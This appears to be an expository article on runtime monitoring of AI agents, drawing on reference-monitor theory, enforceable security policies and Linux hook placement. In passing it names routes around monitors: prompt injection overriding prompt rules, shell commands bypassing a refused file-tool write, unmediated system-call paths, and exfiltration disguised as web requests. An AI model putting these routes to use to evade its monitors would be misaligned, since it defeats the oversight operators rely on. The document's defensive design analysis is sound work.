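# Non-bypassable runtime monitoring of deployed AI models

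## What a monitor that cannot be bypassed is

Runtime monitoring of an AI model means checking what the model does while people are using it, rather than testing it before release. A monitor is non-bypassable if the system around the model prevents any relevant action from taking effect until it has passed the monitor. Computer security specialists developed this idea in the early 1970s for computers on which many people, not all of them trustworthy, ran their own programs. Engineers who build safeguards for AI systems have since adopted its vocabulary and requirements.

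### The layers of a deployed model

A deployed model has three layers. The innermost is the weights, the numbers fixed by training. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in isolation as a function from a sequence of tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text) to a probability distribution over the next token. Such a function has no side effects and keeps no state. The middle layer is the inference server, the software that feeds input to the weights and generates output tokens from them one at a time. The outermost layer is the harness, the ordinary software that turns the model's outputs into actions. An agent is a model run in a loop, where its outputs trigger actions and the results become new input.

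*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a single pass through these layers in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, whose harness runs on the user's machine. Suppose the user asks for an architecture diagram in the file `README.md`. The harness assembles a prompt from the request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the server. The server converts the text into tokens, samples new tokens from the model and converts those back into text. It returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to carry out a named action. In Bolin's example, the call names the tool `shell`, with the command `cat README.md` as its argument, which prints the file's contents. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

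A change to the file happens the same way. The model generates text that names a command for writing the diagram, the harness passes the command to the operating system, and the operating system changes the bytes on the disk. The file stays unchanged until that last step. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user without another tool call.

A model's output becomes an action only when software outside the weights treats it as one, so checks can be placed at several points in that software. The server could examine the tokens before sending them on, the harness could examine the tool call before running it, and the operating system could examine the write. These checks would have access to different information. If the command is `python fix.py`, the harness receives a request to run a script, while the operating system handles every file that the script opens. A check at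 one point also doesn't cover the others. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, applies only to the built-in shell tool. Tools that the user connects from other programs have to enforce their own limits.

### Anderson's three requirements

The concept that ties these observations together comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to be able to share and program one computer. Anderson reported that the usual defences were inadequate because they were designed to keep outsiders out, while the new threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. The defence therefore had to be built into whatever controlled the execution of programs. An agent that writes and runs its own code puts its operator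 in much the same position, whether or not anyone thinks of the model as malicious.

The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference that any program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of authorized references. Anderson illustrates the list with an access matrix, taken from a 1972 paper by Graham and Denning. Each row stands for a subject (a user or a program), each column stands for an object such as a file, and each cell holds the permitted operations. A program can write to a file only if the cell in its row and the file's column contains "write".

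A mechanism that implements this has to satisfy three requirements, and Anderson gives a reason for each:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the designers exempt some group of programs from the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and the other two requirements then apply to them as well.
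- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that the check takes place correctly in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) equates the third requirement with provability, meaning that one must be able to show that the mechanism is complete, faithful to the security model and correctly implemented. The study also extends the requirement that the mechanism always be invoked to the operating system itself.

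The commercial systems of the day met none of these requirements. Anderson's example is GCOS III, an operating system for the Honeywell 635. The hardware had a rudimentary monitor, a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran in a privileged state in which the hardware suspended the check. If GCOS III itself is counted as the reference monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. As evidence that tampering was possible, Anderson cites only the number of successful break-ins.

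Later work has mostly reworded Anderson's requirements rather than changed them. *Multiple independent levels of safety and security*, a 2005 paper on systems that handle several levels of classified information, uses the acronym NEAT: non-bypassable, evaluatable, always invoked and tamper-proof. This splits one of Anderson's requirements in two. "Always invoked" means that the monitor checks every access on the path where it sits, and "non-bypassable" means that no other path exists, including paths through lower-level mechanisms. A harness can check every tool call and still be easy to bypass if a script it has started can open files directly. Anderson's own wording appears almost unchanged in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, in an entry reproduced in csf.tools' *AC-25*. None of the catalogue's baselines includes that entry, even the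 one for high-impact systems, so most organisations that follow the catalogue are under no pressure to build such a monitor.

### Complete mediation and the trusted computing base

Three years after the Air Force study, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) stated the second of Anderson's requirements as a general design principle called complete mediation, under which every access to every object must be checked for authority. For agents, complete mediation means that no relevant action can take effect without passing the monitor.

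The principle covers normal operation as well as start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are tempted to switch checks off. It also requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since then. They also saw that gaps in mediation tend to go unnoticed, because people doing their ordinary work do not try improper paths. They therefore argued for keeping protection mechanisms simple enough to inspect line by line.

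The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means that security depends on the part, whether or not the part deserves trust. Everything outside the base can be faulty or hostile without breaking the guarantee, which is why a small base is desirable. Researchers at the Australian institute NICTA formally proved the correctness of a whole operating system kernel, a small one called seL4, but such proofs take a lot of work, and the work grows with the amount of code.

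For an AI agent, the natural aim is to leave the model outside the trusted computing base. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) does this by running the whole agent in a virtual machine and placing a monitor at its edge. The trusted computing base consists of the host computer, the isolation layer and the monitor. The agent and its model are untrusted and may attempt any operation. Frontier models usually run on the provider's servers, so the agent needs an open channel to the provider, and the design has to assume that the provider does not collude with an attacker. This assumption is unnecessary if the model runs inside the virtual machine.

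Two families of Microsoft Windows show the difference a reference monitor makes. Windows 95 and its successors in the 9x line had none, so any program the user started could open any file on the local disk, including system files. The Windows NT line, which includes Windows 2000 and XP, has a kernel component that compares the identity behind a request with the permissions on the object. A program without the right to change a file receives an error, regardless of how it is written. NT was designed to contain a reference monitor, but it is not known to satisfy Anderson's requirements. The kernel around the monitor is large, and it is unclear whether anybody has independently verified that the monitor is tamper-proof.

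### Guarantees by construction

A guarantee holds "by construction" if it follows from how the parts of a system are connected. If an environment has a fixed set of channels to the outside, a monitor sits on every channel, and nothing goes out until the monitor releases it, then nothing leaves the environment unchecked. This guarantee doesn't depend on the goals, understanding or instructions of the agent inside, so it holds equally for a helpful agent, a confused one and one that an attacker controls completely.

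Everything depends on the first assumption. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which describes a gate that checks an agent's requests before executing them, states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, and that this requires isolation. If an agent can delete messages from a mailbox directly while an approved tool is reading the same mailbox, the checks on the tool do not make the mailbox safe.

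Whether an agent has a way around the monitor depends on the particular system, and designers get it wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a gateway for agents' tool calls into an operating system kernel, first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system were mediated. It withdrew the claim after a later enumeration on the running system found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated. Mediation was complete for tool calls and for the functions that the runtime offered to agents, but six paths through direct system calls still had no gate.

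Trying and failing to break into the system is no substitute for such an enumeration. In 1972 the Air Force already had "tiger teams", groups of specialists who tried to break into its computers. Anderson thought their work established little beyond the flaws they found, because a system's security is still unknown after an attack fails. He also thought there was little chance of adding security later unless the designers planned for it from the start.

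Operators commonly write rules such as "do not modify files outside this folder" into a model's prompt, but Li and colleagues conclude that rules of this kind meet none of Anderson's requirements. Nothing forces the model to consult the rule before it generates a command, because the rule is just one more part of the input. Web pages and files that the agent reads enter the same input, so an attacker can interfere with the rule by planting contrary instructions in them (an attack known as indirect prompt injection). The model itself applies the rule, and it is far too large for the kind of complete analysis that Anderson had in mind.

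Hempel and colleagues grant that prompts and training make an agent less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but these provide no structural guarantee that it will not. In Codex, for example, the harness adds a message to the prompt describing which folders the agent may write to, and a sandbox separately restricts the shell tool. If the model ignores the message, the sandbox still restricts shell commands, but a tool outside the sandbox is unrestricted unless it has its own checks. Such gaps also occur in practice. Li and colleagues found in tests of three coding agents that a write refused by the file tool could go through the shell.

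### Seeing, stopping and judging

People who call an AI system "monitored" may mean that the monitor observes every relevant action, that it can stop an action before it takes effect, or that it correctly identifies which actions to stop. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true without the next being true.

A complete log that somebody reads the following morning records every action but cannot prevent any of them. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks the requests an agent's tools make to the operating system kernel, treats a request as mediated only if it is evaluated before the kernel carries it out, so that a refused operation never happens. An observer that reacts afterwards, however quickly, cannot recall a file that has already reached a stranger's server.

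The third claim differs in kind from the first two. In the design of Hempel and colleagues, the first two correspond to what they call confinement, meaning that effects leave the environment only through the monitor and only after it releases them. They derive confinement from the design and the assumptions about its trusted base. They call the decision about which effects to release authorization, and for that they offer only measurements, not a guarantee. In their example, an agent sets up a software project by following a guide from the internet. The guide includes a step to install a small script that runs automatically before each commit (a recorded change to the code). Legitimate guides often include this step, but an attacker might include it too, to have the script steal a key. The monitor sees the write and can block it, but that doesn't settle whether it should.

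Anderson's panel could largely set this problem aside. The reference monitor of 1972 enforced a list that an external authority had drawn up. The military had such an authority, along with clearances, classifications and written rules about who could read what, so the monitor only had to look up the answer correctly. The user of an agent, by contrast, describes the task in a sentence or two and grants the agent broad access to carry it out. An agent misled by an attacker can do harm without exceeding that access, so checking its actions against a list of permitted files will not reveal the harm. There are also rules that no runtime monitor can enforce, even one that sees every action, and this limit does not depend on how hard the judgement is.

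## Which rules a monitor can enforce even if it sees everything

A monitor that receives every action of an agent before the action takes effect, and can halt the agent at any point, still cannot enforce some rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies these rules for a class of mechanisms called EM, short for execution monitoring. An EM mechanism follows the steps of a running program, the target, and terminates it when the next step would violate the policy. It bases this decision only on the steps the target has taken and the one it is about to take. The class includes reference monitors and firewalls, but not compilers and theorem provers, which examine the program's code and can draw conclusions about runs that have not happened.

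### Safety properties

Schneider represents an execution as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and a target as the set of all executions it could produce. The argument is the same whether a step is a machine instruction or a tool call. A policy is a predicate on such sets, meaning a test that takes a whole set of executions and returns true or false. This definition is deliberately broad, to cover everything people would normally call a security policy. An EM mechanism can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions.

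The mechanism observes only a single execution, so the policy must apply to executions one at a time. That requires a test p for single executions, where a target satisfies the policy exactly when each of its executions passes p. Such a policy is called a property.

Failure must also be permanent, meaning that if a finite execution fails p, every longer execution that begins with it must fail too. If a mechanism allows a failing execution because later steps could fix it, the target might stop before those steps, and the mechanism then has no way to correct the failure. The rule "every payment has a receipt" doesn't meet this condition, because a payment alone fails p but a payment followed by a receipt passes.

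Finally, every failure must be evident after a finite number of steps. An agent that runs forever without deleting its temporary files violates the rule "the agent eventually deletes its temporary files", but not at any particular step, because it could always delete them next. If we instead count every run as a failure until the agent deletes the files, failure is no longer permanent, because a later deletion reverses it.

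A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, a term the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced for rules under which some "bad thing" never happens. In this technical sense, the bad thing need not be harmful. Schneider concludes that no EM mechanism can enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Access control is a safety property because it rules out a specific bad thing, an attempt at a forbidden operation. "Nobody waits forever for a resource" is not a safety property, because someone who has waited any length of time could still get access later.

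A monitor that can only halt the target can forbid actions but cannot compel them. Schneider's example is a rule that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver the service. A seller who takes the money and then stops still complies with this rule. The stronger rule, that delivery must follow payment, is not a safety property, so such a monitor cannot enforce it.

Safety properties can be combined. If several execution monitoring (EM) mechanisms run on the same target, together they enforce all of their policies, so an operator can add a rule about payments without weakening an existing rule about files.

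### A security automaton at work

Schneider also showed how to build the monitor from a security automaton, which consists of a set of states, a starting state and a list of permitted transitions. (He allows several starting states, but one is enough here.) Before the target takes each step, the monitor passes that step to the automaton. If the automaton has a transition for it from its current state, the target performs the step and the automaton moves to its next state. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the target.

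His simplest example prohibits sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", where it permits every step, and a FileRead moves it to the state "file read". There it permits every step except Send, for which it has no transition. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find out which quarter's sales figures a colleague needs and then send them:

| Step the agent proposes | State before the step | Result |
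|---|---|---|
| Send: "Which quarter do you need?" | no file read | permitted, state unchanged |
| FileRead: `sales.csv` | no file read | permitted, state becomes "file read" |
| Write a summary to `summary.txt` | file read | permitted, state unchanged |
| Send: the summary | file read | no transition, so the monitor terminates the agent |

The automaton stopped the summary from being sent. It only had to record whether the agent had read a file, and did not need to interpret any message. Because it did not interpret messages, it would also have stopped a last message that said only "running late".

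*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents that use tools, using an email and payments assistant as its example. The monitor again needs to remember only one fact to enforce the rule "after the user revokes access, send nothing", but it must keep a running total for every recipient to enforce a daily cap on transfers to each one. Some safety properties require memory that grows without bound, though Schneider saw no sign that the policies of real systems do.

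### Why secrecy is not a safety property

A rule like "no Send after FileRead" is usually meant to stop the contents of files from leaking. A more direct rule would be that messages must not reveal anything about the file. This is an information flow policy, and it fails the condition that each execution can be judged on its own. Whether a message reveals something about a file depends on what the agent would have sent in other executions, where the file was different.

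For example, suppose an agent reads a file containing a secret bit and then proposes a meeting at three or four o'clock. Agent A always proposes three and agent B always proposes four, so neither reveals the bit. Any test that judges single executions therefore has to pass all four combinations of bit and time. Agent C proposes three if the bit is 0 and four if it is 1, which reveals the bit to anyone who knows this pattern. But both of C's possible executions are among those four combinations, so the test passes C as well. When C reads a 0 and proposes three, the monitor observes exactly what it would have observed if A had read a 0.

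A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter policy. Schneider notes that every mechanism claiming to prevent information flow enforces a policy that implies the absence of the flow but is not equivalent to it. One such policy is "No Send after FileRead". Messages sent before the agent reads the file cannot depend on its contents, and the policy allows no messages afterwards. However, it stops A and B along with C, which is a serious drawback because most of what people want from an assistant involves reading something and then writing to someone. In the extreme case, a policy that permits no execution prevents every leak. Monitors that track the origin of data also enforce a substitute for secrecy, though a more precise one.

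### Actions that a monitor cannot prevent

A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but it cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is a guarantee that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because any violation shows after a finite time, but the monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. If the limit counted the target's steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by halting the target, which would also stop the count.

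Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built this observation into the theory. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent by terminating the system, and only-observable ones, which it can observe but not prevent. A clock tick is only observable, and for most monitors an administrator's decision to give somebody a new role is too. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, make a similar distinction for AI systems, where a safeguard can suppress events that the system controls but cannot control what users do or what changes in the environment.

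The definition of enforceability in Basin and colleagues starts from a set U of traces, meaning sequences of actions that can actually occur. If a trace is in U, so are all its beginnings. A policy P is a set of permitted traces. P is enforceable if there is an algorithm that takes the trace so far together with the next action, answers "accept" or "reject", and meets four requirements:

- It always reaches an answer when the monitor consults it.
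- It accepts the empty trace, so the system can start.
- It accepts whenever the next action is only observable.
- The traces in U that survive are exactly the traces in U that P permits. A trace survives if the algorithm accepts every finite beginning of it, including the whole trace if that is finite.

The last requirement combines soundness and transparency. Soundness means that every trace the monitor lets through complies with the policy, and transparency means that the monitor lets through every compliant trace. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could count as enforcing a rule about email by blocking all email.

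Two timing rules show how enforceability depends on which actions the monitor can control. The first forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. Failures and clock ticks are only observable, but logins are controllable, so the monitor can enforce this rule by refusing logins after a failure until enough ticks have passed. The second rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request, and the monitor cannot enforce it. Suppose a request is followed by three ticks and no delivery. This trace still complies, because the delivery could come next, so transparency requires the monitor to accept it. If a fourth tick comes instead, the monitor has to accept that too, because ticks are only observable, and the trace then violates the rule. Refusing all requests in advance would not help, because it would also block the traces in which the delivery arrives on time.

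Ray's rule about revoked access has the same form as the login rule. The monitor cannot control whether the user revokes access, but it can block every message the agent tries to send afterwards. The rule "Answer every complaint within an hour" has the same form as the delivery rule, and a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce it.

Basin and colleagues' general condition for enforceability is a modified form of safety in which every violation must trace back to a controllable action that leaves no permitted continuation. For the login rule, that action is the forbidden login. The deadline rule has no such action, because a delivery could still satisfy it until the final tick, which the monitor cannot control. Basin and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient, provided that the policy permits the empty trace and an algorithm can decide which finite traces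 are still on a permitted path.

Whether a monitor can enforce a rule can depend on whether it can prevent a single action or only observe it. Basin and colleagues consider a rule that after a failure, a system must undo its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could prevent failures, but not if it could only observe them, because a second failure during the rollback would already violate the rule. For rules written as finite automata, an algorithm can determine in advance whether a rule is enforceable, given which actions the monitor can prevent and which it can only observe. This can take a lot of computation. No algorithm can do this in general for rules written as pushdown automata, which add an unlimited stack for memory.

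### Monitors that read the record afterwards

If every action is only observable, a monitor cannot enforce any policy that excludes something that can occur. Basin and colleagues do not state this consequence, but it follows from their definition. The algorithm accepts the empty trace. Once it has accepted a trace and all its beginnings, it must accept any next action that can occur, because that action is only observable. So it accepts every finite trace in U, one action at a time. An infinite trace survives if the algorithm accepts all its finite beginnings, so every infinite trace in U survives too. The definition requires the surviving traces to be exactly those in U that P permits, so P must permit every trace in U.

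When a monitor reads an agent's transcript after the run, every action in the transcript is only observable to it, because the action has already taken effect. Even a perfectly accurate monitor would prevent none of the violations it finds.

Detecting violations is still useful when a monitor cannot prevent them. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) proposes a common interface for agent monitors and distinguishes runtime verification from runtime enforcement. Verification observes an execution and analyses its trace, while enforcement also controls whether an operation goes ahead. Basin and colleagues describe detection as the simpler problem, since the monitor only has to report violations. For instance, a monitor can report a missed delivery deadline as soon as the fourth tick arrives, although it could not have prevented the miss.

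Some designers of agent software record whether they are offering prevention or only detection. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), a design for governing agents that run on different systems, labels an approval "observe_only" if the evidence for it arrives after the action has run or the agent has aborted, and does not claim to have prevented the action. A separate label marks approvals where the governing software can pause the agent before there are side effects. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer between agents and the actions they request, points out that logging systems cannot refuse an action because they are not on the path of execution, even if their logs are complete and tamper-proof. Alerts, rollbacks and compensating actions all come after the effects, though a rollback can still undo some of them, for instance by restoring a deleted file from a backup.

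The conclusion changes if a later action is still controllable. Suppose a reviewer reads transcripts every night and can revoke an agent's credentials. The reviewer can only observe the actions in the transcript but can control the next day's actions, much as in the rule about failures and logins. The reviewer can therefore enforce "an agent whose transcript has been flagged makes no further tool calls", but not "no agent ever deletes the customer database". The reviewer also can't guarantee that an agent makes at most one fraudulent transfer, unless another mechanism limits the number of transfers between reviews. More frequent reviews shorten the time in which an agent can do damage, but an irreversible action can be prevented only by a check before it happens.

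In Hempel and colleagues' design, the monitor only has to act before an effect becomes irreversible, so it does not have to check at the moment of the request and can hold the effect until more is known.

### Edit automata

Monitors that hold back actions go beyond Schneider's model, in which the monitor must accept an action or halt the target. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call Schneider's kind of monitor a truncation automaton. They prove that truncation automata enforce exactly the safety properties that a computer can check and that permit the empty execution. They then study edit automata, which can suppress actions the target attempts and insert actions it did not attempt.

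A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can store the target's actions without carrying them out, while behaving as if it had. Once the stored sequence complies with the policy, the monitor inserts the whole sequence into the real execution.

An edit automaton can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. This is not a safety property because an execution without an audit becomes valid as soon as the audit happens. If the program attempts two writes and then an audit, the automaton suppresses the writes until the audit arrives, then releases all three actions in their original order. If the audit never arrives, the automaton never releases the writes, so the observable execution is empty, which the rule permits.

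Ligatti and colleagues show that this method works for infinite renewal properties. Under these properties, every valid endless execution has infinitely many valid beginnings, and every invalid one has only finitely many. The monitor therefore keeps reaching points where it can release what it has stored if the execution is valid, and eventually stops releasing anything if it is invalid. The class includes every safety property and also rules for transactions, where an execution may be invalid halfway through a transaction and valid again at its end.

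Even a monitor that sees everything cannot enforce every reasonable rule. One example is the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program could open resources 1 and 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, and so on forever. It eventually closes each resource, but after the first step at least one is always open. A monitor that holds back the program's actions until nothing is open would therefore block a valid program forever.

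The larger limitation for agents is that a monitor can pretend to carry out an action only if nobody outside has to respond. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it, and then decide not to send the message, because there is no reply unless the message was really sent. Actions whose effect depends on when they happen cause a similar problem. A monitor may also be unable to insert some actions because it lacks a secret key that they require.

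Ray concludes that a gate that must decide on a tool call before an irreversible effect can enforce only safety properties, even if it can replace the agent's action with a different one. His example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that has to decide at once can't enforce the rule this way, because it can't retract a payment it has let through, and refusing the payment would block agents that would have confirmed it. In practice, holding the payment also fails if the confirmation is the bank's response to it, because the bank won't respond to a payment it hasn't received.

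What matters, then, is what the monitor can do with each particular action. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort actions by whether a monitor can prevent them and whether it can insert them. The table below gives their examples, with the clock tick of Basin and colleagues in the last row:

| Can the monitor prevent it? | Can the monitor insert it? | Examples |
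|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | opening a file, sending data over a network |
| yes | no | sending an email, decrypting a file |
| no | yes | an extra delay before handling a request |
| no | no | a clock tick |

Ligatti and colleagues assume that every action belongs in the top row. In Schneider's model, the monitor can prevent every action but insert none.

A monitor that can insert actions can also enforce some deadlines that a monitor that can only halt the system cannot. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) studies enforcers that can issue commands at any time, not only in response to something the system does. If such an enforcer can make the delivery itself, it can do so just before time runs out. For an agent, this would cover a rule like "close temporary access within ten minutes", because ordinary software can close it, but not "write a correct answer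 within ten minutes", which only the agent may be able to do.

### What the theorems assume

All these results assume that the monitor can tell which actions are bad. Another of Ray's rules for the email assistant forbids emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. This rule is a safety property, but someone or something has to decide whether a message contains personal data. In practice a model decides, and it makes mistakes, whereas the theorem assumes a judge that is always right.

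Ray also tested fallible judges by running an agent through 949 test episodes with and without a gate. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 45 episodes and the agent completed 25% of its tasks. A strict gate reduced successful attacks to 4, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and task completion fell to 18%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, which was not a significant improvement. The agent and the judges were small models, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger ones. Still, the experiment shows that a monitor that can stop every call can be far from transparent.

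Another assumption is that the monitor observes enough to make the decision. Alglave and Cousot describe an agent that helps a woman renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready, but she then edits a required field. A guard that reads only the record cannot detect the edit. Alglave and Cousot prove that a guard can accept every good case and no bad ones only if cases that look the same to it always require the same decision. Otherwise, a guard that never accepts a bad case must reject some good ones. In this example, it would have to refuse every submission or check the draft again.

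The rules also depend on how their actions are defined. Schneider points out that his automaton prevents messages from being sent after a file read only if every way of sending a message counts as Send. He warns that there might be many ways, some obvious and others buried deep within the target. An agent with a shell could send the text of the file with an upload command, or by requesting a web page whose address contains the text. If the monitor does not recognise such a request as a Send, the automaton stays in its "file read" state and permits the step.

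## How conventional software places its security checks

A program on an ordinary computer can usually reach the same file or network connection in many ways, so operating systems have the same problem as Schneider's `Send`. Engineers build a single gate that every request from a program has to pass. Behind the gate they place hooks, which are points in the code where the system intercepts an operation and hands it to the monitor. The hooks have to cover every sensitive operation, meaning every operation the security policy governs.

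### The gate between a program and the kernel

The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, in which it blocks instructions that control devices and lets a program use only the memory assigned to it by the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, a program makes a system call. It puts a number that stands for "open" into a register, along with the arguments, and executes a special instruction. The processor then switches to privileged mode and continues at an address that the kernel set when the machine started. Because the program can't choose this address, it can't jump past a security check placed there.

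A monitor at the system call interface would be easy to build. Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002) point out in *Linux Security Modules* that a kernel module could do this by overwriting entries in the system call table, with no other change to Linux. They decided against it because such a check is open to race conditions, may duplicate the kernel's own work and may lack the context for a good decision.

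The race arises because a request to open a file contains only a name, stored in the program's own memory. Suppose the monitor reads the name `notes.txt` and approves the request. Before the kernel reads the name, another thread of the same program replaces it with the name of a password file. The kernel then opens a file that the monitor did not approve. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The monitor could copy the name and work out which file it refers to, but that repeats the kernel's work, and the kernel may still open a different file if somebody renames a folder in between.

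It is also hard to tell what some system calls will do. Drivers and file systems use a single call, `ioctl`, for many unrelated commands. Since 2019, Linux has had an interface called io_uring that lets a program queue file and network operations in memory it shares with the kernel. A filter on system calls cannot inspect the individual operations in the queue.

Some rules need checks outside the kernel. Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha (2005), in *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework*, give the example of a rule against pasting text from a high-security window into a low-security one. Cut and paste is an operation of the window server, an ordinary program, and the kernel has no representation of it, so the rule needs a hook in the window server. Schneider made the general point that policies written in terms of an operating system's own concepts often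 only approximate what people want.

### Hooks inside the Linux kernel

Linux Security Modules (LSM), the framework that Wright and colleagues designed, grew out of a 2001 meeting of kernel developers. The US National Security Agency presented SELinux, its system of stricter access rules, and argued that Linux needed support for such rules. Several projects had competing designs. According to *Linux Security Module Framework*, a paper by the LSM developers, Linus Torvalds preferred to let each project load its own security model as a module, partly because he had no expertise in sophisticated security policy. He asked for a framework that was generic, simple and efficient, and that changed the kernel as little as possible.

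LSM places its hooks just before the kernel accesses one of its internal objects. When a program opens a file, the kernel first finds the inode, its internal record of the file. It then checks for errors and applies the usual owner and group permissions. If these checks pass, it calls the hook and passes the inode to the security module, which allows the access or returns an error. The module checks the same object that the kernel is about to use, so the program can't get around the check by changing the name.

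Wright and colleagues put a hook directly before the step that creates a directory. A hook in Linux's existing general function for checking permissions would have covered many operations at once, but for directory creation, that function receives neither the type of operation nor the new directory's name. They added a second hook after the directory is created, which lets the module label it but runs too late to prevent its creation.

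Most LSM hooks can only restrict access. If the kernel's own checks refuse a request, the kernel usually doesn't consult the module. This leaves mediation intact, since a refused request has no effect, but a module that keeps a log will have no record of many failed attempts. Someone who wants to detect an intruder trying to access one resource after another needs a different source of data.

LSM leaves the policy to the module, but the positions of the hooks determine which operations a policy can control. The designers chose those positions based on what the existing Linux security projects needed for access control. They did not try to satisfy every wish, because the changes would have been too invasive for the kernel's maintainers. In networking, they wrote detailed hooks for three protocol families that they considered essential to a minimally useful system and left others for later.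 They covered routing tables only coarsely, again because finer hooks would have disturbed too much code.

LSM added little overhead. Compiling a kernel took at most 0.3% longer with it, and a web server handled about 5 to 7% fewer connections per second. Wright and colleagues booted and used kernels with the new hooks but left systematic testing to other members of the project.

### Testing whether the hooks are complete

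Moving the checks from the system call entrance into the kernel made them harder to verify, because a reviewer no longer has just one place to look. LSM hooks are scattered through the kernel's source code, and each has to come before the right operation on every path that leads there. In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) describe this as a trade-off for the framework's better security and speed. They built tools that check the hooks while the kernel is running, but the tools can only examine paths that the test programs use.

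To cover the other paths, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, used a type checker, a program that examines source code without running it and reports values of the wrong kind. They labelled variables that refer to protected kernel objects "unchecked". After a hook had approved an object, the code continued with a new variable labelled "checked". Functions that read or write a protected object's fields accepted only "checked" variables, so the tool reported an error if an unchecked object could reach one of them.

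In Linux 2.4.9, the tool reported 524 such paths across four parts of the kernel. Most were false alarms. Many of them ended in functions that only initialise an object or count how many users it has. Zhang and colleagues identified these functions by hand and removed them from the analysis, which left 126 paths:

| Part of the kernel | Paths reported at first | Paths left after the removal |
|---|---|---|
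| File system | 73 | 37 |
| Memory management | 18 | 14 |
| Networking | 431 | 73 |
| Communication between processes | 2 | 2 |

At least one error was exploitable. A program that wants to lock a file gives the kernel a file descriptor, a number that stands for an open file. The kernel looked up the file and called the hook, but a later function looked up the same number again. Between the two lookups, a second thread could attach the number to another file. The hook would approve a lock on the attacker's own file, and the kernel would lock a file that the attacker was only allowed to read. For example, an attacker could lock a file that every user can read and that the login program needs to lock. The hook ran every time, so tests with well-behaved programs would probably never have revealed the problem. Later kernels included a fix.

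Zhang and colleagues also distinguished complete mediation from what they call complete authorization, which requires the hooks that run to check every permission the operation needs. Deleting a file requires permission to search the directory, to write to it and to remove that file. A kernel that checked only one of these permissions would have a hook on the path but would lack complete authorization. They used results from their runtime tools to find out which permissions each operation needs.

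Their analysis does not prove that Linux mediates everything. They selected twelve types of kernel object, including files, sockets and processes, and assumed that programs can reach the rest of the kernel's data only through user-level objects such as these. They wrote that whether this assumption is true was a separate problem. The tool also ignored global variables and could miss an object that the code had extracted from a larger structure.

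Ganapathy and colleagues went further and used a tool, TAHOE, to place the hooks. It needs a list of sensitive operations, and they compiled one with 504 entries from existing security modules, including SELinux. TAHOE first analyses each hook's code to find which of these operations the hook authorizes. It then uses about 100 handwritten patterns to work out which operations each kernel function performs. For example, one pattern treats a function as removing a directory if it sets an inode's size to zero and reduces its link count. Finally, TAHOE guards each function with hooks that together authorize all the sensitive operations the function performs.

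Ganapathy and colleagues compared TAHOE's placement with the one SELinux's developers had worked out by hand, and assumed the manual placement was free of errors. For 26 file hooks, which the developers had placed at 40 locations, TAHOE added 13 unnecessary hooks and missed 4 necessary ones. For 12 socket hooks at 12 locations, it added 4 unnecessary hooks and missed none. One of the four misses came from missing patterns. The other three involved a hook that TAHOE didn't place because it updates a record inside SELinux and doesn't authorize any of the 504 operations on the list. The researchers say that adding a new operation to the list would fix this.

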